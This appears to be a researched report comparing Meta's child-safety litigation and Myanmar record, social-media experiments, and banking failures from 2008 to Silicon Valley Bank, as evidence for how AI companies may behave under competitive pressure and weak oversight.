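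Much of the evidence came from Meta's own research. In a June 2019 document, staff reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who befriend children in order to abuse them) were teenagers. An employee wrote in an October 2020 chat that the "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. In August 2022 another team estimated that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it so late at night that they were probably losing sleep. Witnesses also described a 2018 internal report that classed autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like".

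Meta published regular reports on harmful content. But an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that they measured only how well Meta dealt with the problems it detected. Biedscheid found that the reports were hard to access and were not enough to correct what Meta had said about its platforms.

He found that Meta's services help people keep in touch, help members of marginalized groups find each other, and help small businesses reach customers. He also found that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X share responsibility for the harm, and that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a child's intimate images. He cited a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok, 50% used Instagram and 20% used Facebook. But school staff testified that Instagram caused them the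 most trouble.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. New Mexico had asked for $953 million, according to Koch (2026), in *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*. He cut the plan from 15 years to five and reduced the sum again because other companies had contributed to the harm. He also ordered Meta to:

- limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day;
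- stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours;
- stop recommending their accounts to adults they do not know;
- prevent them from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its AI chatbots.

He said that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, and had then seemed surprised that they did not use the chatbots as instructed.

The judge rejected Meta's claim that Section 230 protected it from the lawsuit, because the state was suing over the design of the platforms and not over users' posts. But he refused several of the state's largest requests. He thought Section 230 and the First Amendment probably prevented him from ordering changes to the recommendation algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay, even though he had found that these features contribute to compulsive use. He also worried about handicapping one company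 while its rivals carried on as before. He refused to appoint an outside monitor because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure.

Meta said it would appeal, which the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected to take "months, if not years" (KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026)). The order covers only children in New Mexico, and PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) says it is unresolved how well the safeguards would protect them. Before the second trial, Meta had said that no company could meet the state's demands and that it might have to withdraw from New Mexico (Fortune, 2026).

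### Los Angeles and the multistate settlement

In the Los Angeles case over a young woman's mental health, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. That sum is tiny for either company, but it is the only one of these verdicts that holds a company other than Meta responsible, and it concerns harm to an identified person.

The largest child-safety case was settled before a verdict. A coalition of 29 states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and the trial opened in August 2026. Later that month Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, by Searchlight New Mexico's count, representing several territories and every state except New Mexico and Florida. Meta agreed to add safety measures for young users and to pay a sum that Reuters put at $17.1 billion and the Associated Press at $18 billion. Reuters' figure includes the $459.2 million that six states receive for claims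 over Cambridge Analytica, so those claims do not explain the difference. Rounding might explain part of it.

Torrez complained that the settlement omits child protections that New Mexico had already won (Fortune, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). Florida is pursuing its own case, in which Meta has again relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment. A judge refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, and Meta appealed (WLRN, *Meta is fighting Florida's lawsuit targeting Facebook and Instagram*, 2025).

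| Case | Who decided | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety (March 2026) | Jury | Meta misled the public about risks to young users | $375 million |
| Los Angeles, one plaintiff (March 2026) | Jury | Meta and YouTube were negligent | $6 million |
| New Mexico, child safety (August 2026) | Judge | Facebook and Instagram contributed to a public nuisance | $567 million |
| Multistate case (August 2026) | Settlement | No admission of fault | $17.1 billion or $18 billion |
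| New Mexico, privacy (September and October 2026) | Jury, then judge | 26 statements were misleading | $25 billion |

The settlement is the weakest evidence in the table despite its size. A company may pay billions because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be slow, embarrassing and unpredictable. The $375 million verdict is stronger evidence because jurors heard both sides and decided what was true.

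### Neglected warnings: Haugen and Myanmar

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to *The Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and testified to the US Senate that October. The best-known document was a 2019 slide in which researchers told colleagues that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

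Facebook replied that the newspaper had misrepresented the research. The figure referred to girls who already had such issues, and some of the studies involved only a few dozen teenagers. For 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. These are fair points. The researchers also asked teenagers what they believed Instagram was doing to them, and people are often wrong about causes. So the slide proves that Facebook's staff raised a serious concern, but not that one girl in three was worse off.

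Haugen's documents provide a clearer example of a neglected warning, in which commercial considerations limited the company's response. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. Its data scientists then warned that the change rewarded outrage, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also proposed fixes. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Facebook adopted one for posts about politics and health, but Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if that would greatly reduce user interaction.

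The gravest case is Myanmar, where many people first came online through Facebook. From 2013 onward, researchers and local activists told the company that users were spreading hatred against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2015 one of them warned Facebook's staff that the platform could play the part radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters later found that Facebook had only two people who could review Burmese posts at the start of that year. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

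A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in Myanmar and that its response had been slow and ineffective. In November 2018, when it published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, Facebook conceded that it had not been doing enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. But nobody has measured how much of the violence Facebook caused. The army planned and carried out the attacks, and the UN mission asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to them.

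Inattention seems to explain Facebook's conduct in Myanmar better than greed does, though it is hardly more reassuring. Myanmar was a small market, and Facebook could easily have afforded to hire a hundred more Burmese speakers.

### What the experiments found

Court cases and leaked documents show what a company knew and did, but they are weaker evidence of how social media affects the average user. Researchers have tried to measure that effect by paying people to stop using social media.

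For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would want to be paid to give it up for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. From the roughly 1,700 people who would accept less than $102, they chose some at random to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the rest. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their views on political issues became less polarized. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. After the experiment they used Facebook about a fifth less than the others.

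Meta and outside academics jointly ran a larger set of experiments around the 2020 presidential election. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, comparing people paid to deactivate their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for one. Deactivating for longer had close to zero effect on polarization, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy. In a later paper on the same experiments, the researchers reported that mood improved by 0.06 standard deviations for people who deactivated Facebook and by 0.04 for those who deactivated Instagram. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

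Other teams experimented with what people saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, replacing the algorithm's ranking with a chronological feed for some of them for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In a second experiment, the same researchers removed reshared posts. People saw less political news and knew less about it, but became no less polarized. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) reduced what 23,377 people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude.

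These results are evidence against the popular claim that Facebook's algorithm divided America. The data scientists whose warning about reshares Facebook neglected were probably right that reshares spread bad content, but removing reshares for three months did not make users less hostile to each other.

One important limit of the experiments is their timing. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to suppress unreliable news, so the ordinary feed in the comparison was cleaner than usual. Three months is also short compared with the decade or more that many people had already spent on Facebook. Someone who quits alone still lives among people whose views social media may have shaped. Meta's involvement also calls for some caution. The academics took no money from the company and controlled what they published, but its employees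 handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research sound but thought its independence depended on Meta's permission.

### The dispute over teenage mental health

The participants in these experiments were adults, so the best evidence is least informative about the teenagers the 2026 lawsuits were meant to protect. Studies of teenagers rely more on surveys, and researchers disagree sharply about how to interpret the results.

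The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that social media is a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression since about 2012. They point to the timing of the rise, the finding that heavy users are more depressed, and experiments in which people feel better after cutting down for several weeks. Sceptics reply that unhappy teenagers may use social media more. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Twenge and Haidt objected that this figure covered television as well as Instagram, and that the association is several times larger for girls' use of social media. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across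 the population.

Twenge and Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, testified for New Mexico before Judge Biedscheid. Ward estimated that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Three experts for Meta testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole.

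His conclusion is narrower than it may appear. The legal test that guided him was whether something contributed to a harm as a significant link, possibly alongside other causes. The state did not have to show how large the effect was or rule out every alternative, as a cautious scientist would want. Ward's estimate also drew heavily on a single year's survey of students. He adjusted for the other influences that the survey recorded, but it is hard to tell from one year's answers whether the depression or the scrolling came first. His figures concern social media in general, so they don't isolate Meta's effect.

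Some of the critics' best evidence comes from a natural experiment: Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook reached their college, compared with students at colleges still waiting for it. Because the whole campus joined at roughly the same time, the study captures effects that experiments paying a few individuals to leave would miss. But the students were older than the teenagers in the lawsuits, and the Facebook of 2004 had no algorithmic feed, videos or phone app.

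A small average effect can also hide serious harm. If social media left 95% of users unaffected and made the other 5% worse off by a full standard deviation, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, about what the 2020 experiments found. In the United States, 5% of teenagers is more than a million people. An average mood score is also almost no help in finding out whether Instagram recommended a child's account to a predator. The evidence on that comes from Meta's own documents and from the police, and it doesn't depend on whether Haidt or his critics are right.

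The case against Meta is strongest on what the company said and knew, and on specific dangers such as grooming. It is weaker on the claim that social media made a generation ill, though that may still prove partly true.

### What users say they gain

Most teenagers who use social media like much of it. In a Pew survey from late 2024, 74% of American teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends, and 63% said it gave them a place to show their creative side. Only 14% thought it had a mostly negative effect on them, but 48% thought it had one on people their age, so some must be misjudging its effect either on themselves or on others.

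The prices people put on social media are weaker evidence of its value than they look. A median of $100 a month adds up to an enormous sum across all of Facebook's users, but Allcott and his co-authors found that people asked for less money to stay off Facebook after they had tried doing without it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students about leaving TikTok for four weeks, either alone or with everyone else. On average, students wanted $59 to leave while their classmates stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave together. Many of them used TikTok mainly because the others did, so the number of people who use a product doesn't prove that it makes them better off.

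## What the banking failures showed

Banks lend mostly borrowed money. The owners' share of the money is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first. Take a bank with $100 of assets, $97 of debts and $3 of capital. If the assets lose 4% of their value, the bank has $96 of assets and $97 of debts, so it is insolvent. The owners lose their $3, and someone else has to bear the last $1. With $8 of capital, the bank would have survived the same loss.

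Owners nevertheless prefer thin capital while things go well, because a profit of 60 cents is a 20% return on $3 of capital but only 7.5% on $8. Regulators therefore set a minimum, but before 2008 they increasingly let banks use their own calculations to determine it.

### How banks came to measure their own risk

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards, agreed on its first capital rule in 1988. Under this crude rule, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to companies, whether the borrower was sound or nearly bankrupt. In 1996 the committee let large banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for the securities they traded. In 2004 it agreed on Basel II, which extended this approach to ordinary loans. A bank would estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula turned the estimates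 into a capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve the model, but the bank built it and held the data.

Suppose the bank in the example builds its model on data from years of rising house prices. The model puts the loss in a very bad year at 3%, and the bank holds $3. Data that included a housing slump might have put the loss at 8%. This can happen without anyone lying, but the low estimate more than doubles the owners' return, so people at the bank have little reason to look for the mistake.

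Later research suggests that such mistakes tend to favour the banks. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared different American banks' estimates for the same loans and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German borrowers defaulted more often than the banks' models had predicted. The banks had also charged higher interest on loans covered by the models, so they probably knew the loans were riskier than their official estimates implied.

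Basel II, which people often blame for the 2008 crisis, came too late to explain much of it. A discussant at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference noted that it was not in place in 2006, and even then it was doubtful whether the United States would adopt it. But Wall Street's investment banks were already using their own models under a different rule. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel appointed by Congress, describes how this came about.

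The European Union had told the five largest American investment banks that each needed a single supervisor for the whole company. The banks lobbied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to create a programme for them, and in 2004 it did. The programme was voluntary because the SEC had no clear legal authority to impose it. The SEC let the banks use their own models instead of a fixed formula to calculate how much capital they needed, and expected that they would hold less as a result. Harvey Goldschmid, an SEC commissioner, said at the time, "If anything goes wrong it's going to be an awfully big mess."

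The SEC gave the banks very little supervision along with the new freedom. When Bear Stearns joined, SEC examiners found that its plans for a cash shortage were too optimistic. They also knew that it had borrowed heavily and held a great many mortgage securities, but the SEC did not ask it to reduce either. The SEC then skipped the bank's next annual examination while reorganizing its own staff. Examiners returned in March 2008, the week Bear Stearns collapsed.

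By 2007 the five banks had, by one measure, as much as $40 of assets for every $1 of capital, according to the commission's figures in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*. That is $2.50 of capital per $100 of assets, slightly less than in the example. The models were probably not the only reason, because the same banks had borrowed even more heavily in the late 1990s, under the old formula. Goldschmid thought the SEC had plenty of power to restrain the banks but did not use it.

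### The rating agencies

Rating agencies such as Moody's were supposed to check mortgage securities independently. A bank made these securities by pooling thousands of mortgages and selling slices of the pool. The top slice had first claim on the homeowners' payments, and the bottom slices took the first losses. The lower slices were hard to sell, so banks pooled them into new securities called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The agencies gave most of each CDO their highest rating, triple-A, even though it consisted largely of slices they had rated much lower.

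The rating agencies justified these ratings by assuming that the slices would rarely fail together. Two securities that each have a 10% chance of failing will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Moody's based its estimate of how closely the securities would move together on a period when house prices were rising and few borrowers missed payments. When house prices fell nationwide, the securities failed together. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

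The agencies also had a reason to be generous. The bank that issued a security chose which agencies would rate it and paid them, so a strict agency could lose the business to a rival. The three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, mostly from rating complicated products (Senate Homeland Security Committee). Moody's did not hire enough analysts to keep up. Gary Witt, an analyst there, told the commission that his team had to develop new methods in its spare time. In 2008, SEC staff found that the agencies had not always recorded why they departed from their own models.

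A generous credit rating lowered the capital a bank had to hold, just as an optimistic model did. From 2002, American rules required $1.60 of capital for each $100 of triple-A mortgage securities, a fifth of what they required for an ordinary business loan. So even banks that did not use their own models relied on the rating agencies' models.

HousingWire reported that one rating agency answered the Senate's criticism by saying its downgrades reflected the fall in the housing market and did not cause it. That is a reasonable defence of the downgrades, but it does not explain why so many securities had triple-A ratings to begin with.

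Banks and mortgage lenders failed in ability, benevolence and integrity, often within the same company. Bankers were partly fooling themselves, and Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS lost enormous sums on CDO slices they had kept because they believed them to be the safest. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also found dishonesty. Banks checked samples of the loans they were buying, learned that many did not meet the lenders' own standards, and sold securities backed by those loans without telling investors. Executives at the mortgage lender Countrywide wrote that some of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but the company kept making them.

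### Who paid

The insurance company AIG had promised to cover investors' losses on CDOs without setting money aside for them. When the losses came, the US government committed more than $180 billion to AIG because it feared the company's collapse would bring down others. Bhardwaj puts the cost of the bailouts to American taxpayers at an estimated $498 billion, which includes the value of the risks they took on. The cost in cash alone was much lower, since the Treasury eventually got back more than it had put into the banks.

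The recession cost far more than the rescues. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that about four million American families had lost their homes, more than 26 million people were out of work or could not find enough work, and households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth, some of which had existed only because house prices were too high.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose the bank with $3 of capital can make a bet that has a 90% chance of earning $2 and a 10% chance of losing $30. On average the bet loses $1.20, since 0.9 × $2 is $1.80 and 0.1 × $30 is $3. But the owners can lose only their $3, so they gain $1.50 on average. Lenders who understood this would normally charge the bank more or refuse to lend, but they have less reason to do so if they expect a rescue. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental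 Rescues of “Too-Big-To-Fail” Financial Institutions* (2010) explains that federal rescues protect at least some uninsured lenders.

Economists disagree about how much of the crisis moral hazard explains. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth tied to the share price did no better in the crisis, which suggests that many executives misjudged the risk. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues replied that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers had already taken out a total of more than $2 billion in bonuses and share sales. Either way, self-interest did not keep the banks safe. Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman and a leading advocate of letting banks police themselves, told Congress in October 2008 that he was in "shocked disbelief" that it had not.

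The commission's majority blamed both the banks and their regulators. It concluded that faith in self-policing had stripped away safeguards, and that regulators had ample power in many areas but chose not to use it. Four of the ten commissioners dissented. Three of them, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, argued that banks failed in much the same way in European countries with stricter rules, so an explanation that relied heavily on American deregulation had to be wrong. CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) reports their suggestion that more regulation might not have prevented the crisis. The European failures are strong evidence against blaming deregulation alone, though rules that are stricter overall do not help much if those on capital are weak. IPPR's claim that self-regulation failed in finance is true but incomplete, because public supervision failed too.

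### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on March 10, 2023, after more than a decade of tighter regulation. Its problem was simpler than those of the banks that failed in 2008. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits exceeded the government's insurance limit. When customers learned that the bank had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital, they withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

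The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank seven weeks after the bank failed. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors about its safety and soundness, three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had identified problems with its management as early as 2018. A March 2019 letter said that "significant efforts" were still needed on risk management, and an April 2020 letter described a risk department without enough authority, tools or resources. Yet supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory in 2018, 2019 and 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. They told the bank in November 2021 to improve how it managed its supply of cash, but did not lower its overall rating until August 2022 (Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, 2023). When the bank failed,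 they were still preparing a further downgrade for interest-rate risk and a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement (JD Supra).

In 2022, the bank's risk model showed that rising interest rates could cost the bank more than its internal limit allowed. Managers then changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the estimated risk without changing the bonds the bank held.

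Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had information about its problems but were slow to act on it. The review of the bank's failure found that policy at the time put more emphasis on reducing the burden on banks, expected more evidence from supervisors and made staff reluctant to escalate problems. Supervisors kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus while the bank tripled in size. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve had loosened them further, but the review acknowledged that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank (Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023)).

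Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that examiners had behaved like management consultants and needed to concentrate on core financial risks. One of the 31 warnings gives this some support, since it concerned how finely the bank graded its loans, which had little to do with why it failed. A new AI inspectorate could have the same problem if it checks that companies have the right committees and documents but pays too little attention to what their models can do.

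Regulators then protected every depositor, including those with balances above the insurance limit, and recovered the cost through a levy on other banks. This stopped the panic, but it also gave large depositors less reason to worry about where they keep their money.

The Federal Reserve investigated itself in its review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, though it published more than two dozen confidential documents, many of them embarrassing. In 2026 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, called the collapse a failure of both supervision and management and hired an outside firm to review it again (PYMNTS's *Fed Orders Review of 2023 SVB Collapse*). Senators wrote to her that the new review might be an attempt to shift blame away from the deregulation she had voted for (Senate Banking Committee (2026)), and some analysts doubted the firm's independence (American Banker's *Fed SVB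 probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

### Synapse

Technology companies also have a small record in banking. Synapse was a start-up that connected savings apps, such as Yotta and Juno, to ordinary banks. Customers paid money into an app, the banks held it in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each person. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and more than 100,000 people soon lost access to their savings.

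The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the federal deposit insurer, to sort out the accounts. She first reported that customers should have had $265 million but the banks held $180 million, a shortfall of $85 million (NBC Los Angeles). Later estimates of the shortfall ranged from $65 million to $96 million. In a letter to regulators, she called the effect on customers "devastating" and said many could not pay for food and basic living expenses (PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*). One of the banks, Evolve, blamed Synapse's ledger, while Synapse's chief executive blamed Evolve's technology (Banking Dive).

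The banks eventually returned most of what they held. But when McWilliams asked the court to dismiss the case or convert it to a liquidation, some customers still had not received the money they expected, and she had no budget to find out exactly how much was missing or why (PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*). Customers bore the loss because deposit insurance pays only when a bank fails, and no bank had failed.

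Synapse is evidence about what happens when a company keeps the only complete record of something important and no regulator checks it. It is poor evidence about the character of Google or OpenAI, because it was tiny beside them and had no connection with how they are run.

### What changed after 2008

Regulators rewrote most of the rules that had failed. The next Basel agreement raised the minimum for the most reliable kind of capital, owners' equity, from 2% of a bank's assets to 7% including a buffer, with more for the largest banks. (In both percentages, safer assets count at less than their full value.) It also added a minimum that ignores how risky the assets are, so banks cannot reduce it by using a model that understates risk. Banks may still use their own models, but under a 2017 agreement the result must be at least 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. U.S. regulators also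 stopped using credit ratings in their capital rules, according to the GAO, the government's audit office.

In a stress test, the supervisor uses its own models to estimate how a bank would fare in a hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve's 2025 test assumed that unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The 22 banks tested would have lost about $550 billion, but all would have stayed above their minimum capital. Large banks must also write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how the authorities could close them without a public rescue. For this purpose, the largest banks have to issue debt that the authorities can cancel or convert into shares if the bank fails, so that investors bear the loss before taxpayers do. Some countries also made senior bankers personally answerable for failures in their departments.

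Large banks do seem safer. The biggest American ones more than doubled their equity relative to risk between 2009 and 2016, and they kept lending through the pandemic in 2020, although governments and central banks were supporting their borrowers on an enormous scale. Mendonca and Baily (2026) call the post-crisis approach effective and cite a Congressional Research Service analysis that shows a sharp decline in bank failures. But failures would have fallen after the crisis anyway, so the decline is weaker evidence than it looks. The failures of three large American banks in 2023 were also the second, third and fourth largest in the country's history.

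The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that banks still have far too little capital and should fund 20% to 30% of their total assets with it. Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers found in 2016 that market measures, such as the volatility of bank shares, gave little sign that investors considered large banks safer than before the crisis. Stress tests cover only the dangers that supervisors think of. The severe scenarios of 2022 and 2023 had interest rates falling, but rising rates sank Silicon Valley Bank. When Credit Suisse was close to failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities feared that carrying out its resolution plan would cause a wider panic, so they arranged a takeover by UBS with state guarantees.

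On balance, the reforms probably worked against thin capital, the problem they addressed most directly. Living wills have a much weaker record in a real emergency. The reforms came after a disaster, and Congress loosened some of them ten years later.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies most resemble banks in who gains and who loses. An AI company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so the arithmetic of the bank's $30 bet applies to them too, even if no government promises a rescue. Moral hazard may be worse in AI, because outsiders whom an AI agent harms cannot charge its developer for the risk, whereas lenders can demand higher interest from a reckless bank.

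AI developers also choose how to measure the dangers of their own products, as banks did. With a rival about to release a competing model, they may stop looking once a test gives the answer they need, which is a greater danger than inventing results. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed even though banks had argued that they would be careful because a catastrophe would ruin them too. People sometimes make the same argument about AI companies.

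The two industries are also alike in their complexity. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* notes that both depend on opaque mathematical models that executives barely understand and boards and regulators understand even less. It describes the gap in knowledge between companies and regulators as wider in AI. The wider gap makes outside supervision more necessary and harder to do well.

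The comparison is much weaker for remedies. Capital and deposit insurance work because a bank's losses are sums of money. They could cover some harm from AI, such as the cost of repairing a hacked network, but not a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. Mendonca and Baily accept that none of the banking tools transfers directly, and propose requiring important AI providers to maintain backup systems instead of capital. Backups would protect customers from an outage but would not make a dangerous model safe.

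There is also no agreed measure of AI risk. Bankers can compare forecast defaults with actual ones, and they have records from many earlier crises. INSEAD Knowledge observes that AI has no such history. Developers can measure whether a model completes a hacking task in a test, but nobody knows how to convert that result into a probability of disaster, let alone into a figure like $3 per $100. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could see its losses in dollars and still spent more than a year gathering evidence. An AI inspector who wanted to delay a release would have to persuade the company, and perhaps a court, with much less evidence.

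## Whether past conduct predicts future conduct

The past conduct of Meta and the banks is evidence about how AI companies will behave only if the causes of that conduct are still present. They may be present because the same companies and leaders are now building AI, because AI companies have the same incentives, or because the law leaves AI companies as free as it left social media platforms.

### People, incentives and oversight

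Continuity of company and leadership is strongest at Meta. The company launched a personal AI agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, and it topped the App Store rankings within ten days, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026). Someone deciding how much to tell Muse can reasonably consider what Facebook did with their information. The same reasoning applies less strongly to the other companies with social platforms. It does not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, although both have hired a few people from social media companies. Anthropic hired Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, in 2024, and OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app, in 2025. Having worked at Facebook is not evidence of misconduct, and these two hires are not enough to make Facebook's record apply to either company.

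OpenAI and Anthropic share some incentives with social media companies and banks. OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT, so it now gains, as Facebook did, when users stay longer and reveal more. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep advertisements out of Claude, so the usual explanation of what went wrong with social media doesn't fit it well. But both companies face the main pressures that banks faced, because they are racing against competitors and much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on outsiders.

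All American developers face weak oversight. As of autumn 2026, no federal law required a company to show that a model was safe before releasing it. ByteDance faces somewhat more oversight because Chinese developers must register public chatbots with the government, though the officials who review them care at least as much about political content as about safety.

A company can change its leaders and keep its incentives, and the history of finance gives some idea of which matters more.

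### The same banks in two crises

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors around the world rushed to sell risky assets. Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, lost 44% of its capital in a month, and the Federal Reserve arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) used this episode to test whether banks learn from a crisis. It took 347 American banks and financial firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006, and compared how far each one's shares fell in 1998 and in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The banks hit hardest in 1998 should have done better than others the second time if they had learned from their losses, and worse again if they had kept the way of doing business that caused them.

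Banks that did worse in 1998 also did worse in the financial crisis a decade later. For each percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost a further 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. Of the 347 banks studied, 26 (7.5%) failed by the end of 2009. Allowing for size, debt and other differences, a bank whose shares fell 12.5 points (one standard deviation) more in 1998 was five percentage points more likely to fail.

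About 43% of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006. Losses in 1998 predicted losses in the later crisis about equally well whether or not the chief executive had changed, which is evidence against blaming individual leaders. The banks that did badly both times had more debt, relied more on short-term loans and had grown faster before each crisis. These features did not fully explain the pattern, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues left open what else about the banks' business or culture had persisted.

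The pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the banks in the worst third in 1998, 44% (51 banks) were in the worst third again in the second crisis, compared with the 33% (about 39 banks) expected by chance. The effect appeared only in the larger half of the banks.

Losing money is also not misconduct, since an honest bank can be unlucky. Some banks may have learned from 1998 and bought assets that looked safe but later collapsed. The paper also points out that the risky banks may have served their shareholders well, if profits in good years outweighed the greater chance of failure.

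As a check, Fahlenbrach and colleagues repeated the analysis with share prices from an ordinary stretch of 1997, and these did not predict banks' losses in 2007 and 2008. If a company's conduct in calm conditions is a similarly poor guide to its conduct under pressure, an AI company that has behaved well over a short history, with plenty of money and time, has not yet given much evidence of how it will behave when a rival is about to overtake it.

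### Financial advisers who reoffend

For *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) collected the public records of all 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Because a complaint does not prove wrongdoing, they counted as misconduct only six of the 23 kinds of entry in these records, such as regulatory offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour.

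About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time. Still, most of them did not reoffend during the period. Roughly 1% of all advisers committed misconduct in a given year, so a fivefold risk is about 5% a year. A record of misconduct is therefore a good reason to choose another adviser, though it does not reliably predict what a particular person will do.

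Advisers differ from companies, but the study also found lasting differences between firms. At Oppenheimer & Co., more than one adviser in seven had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firm's executives had records. Leaders seem to matter more here than in the bank study. This may be because executives choose whom to hire and what to punish, whereas a bank's exposure to a crisis depends on loans and debts that a new chief executive inherits.

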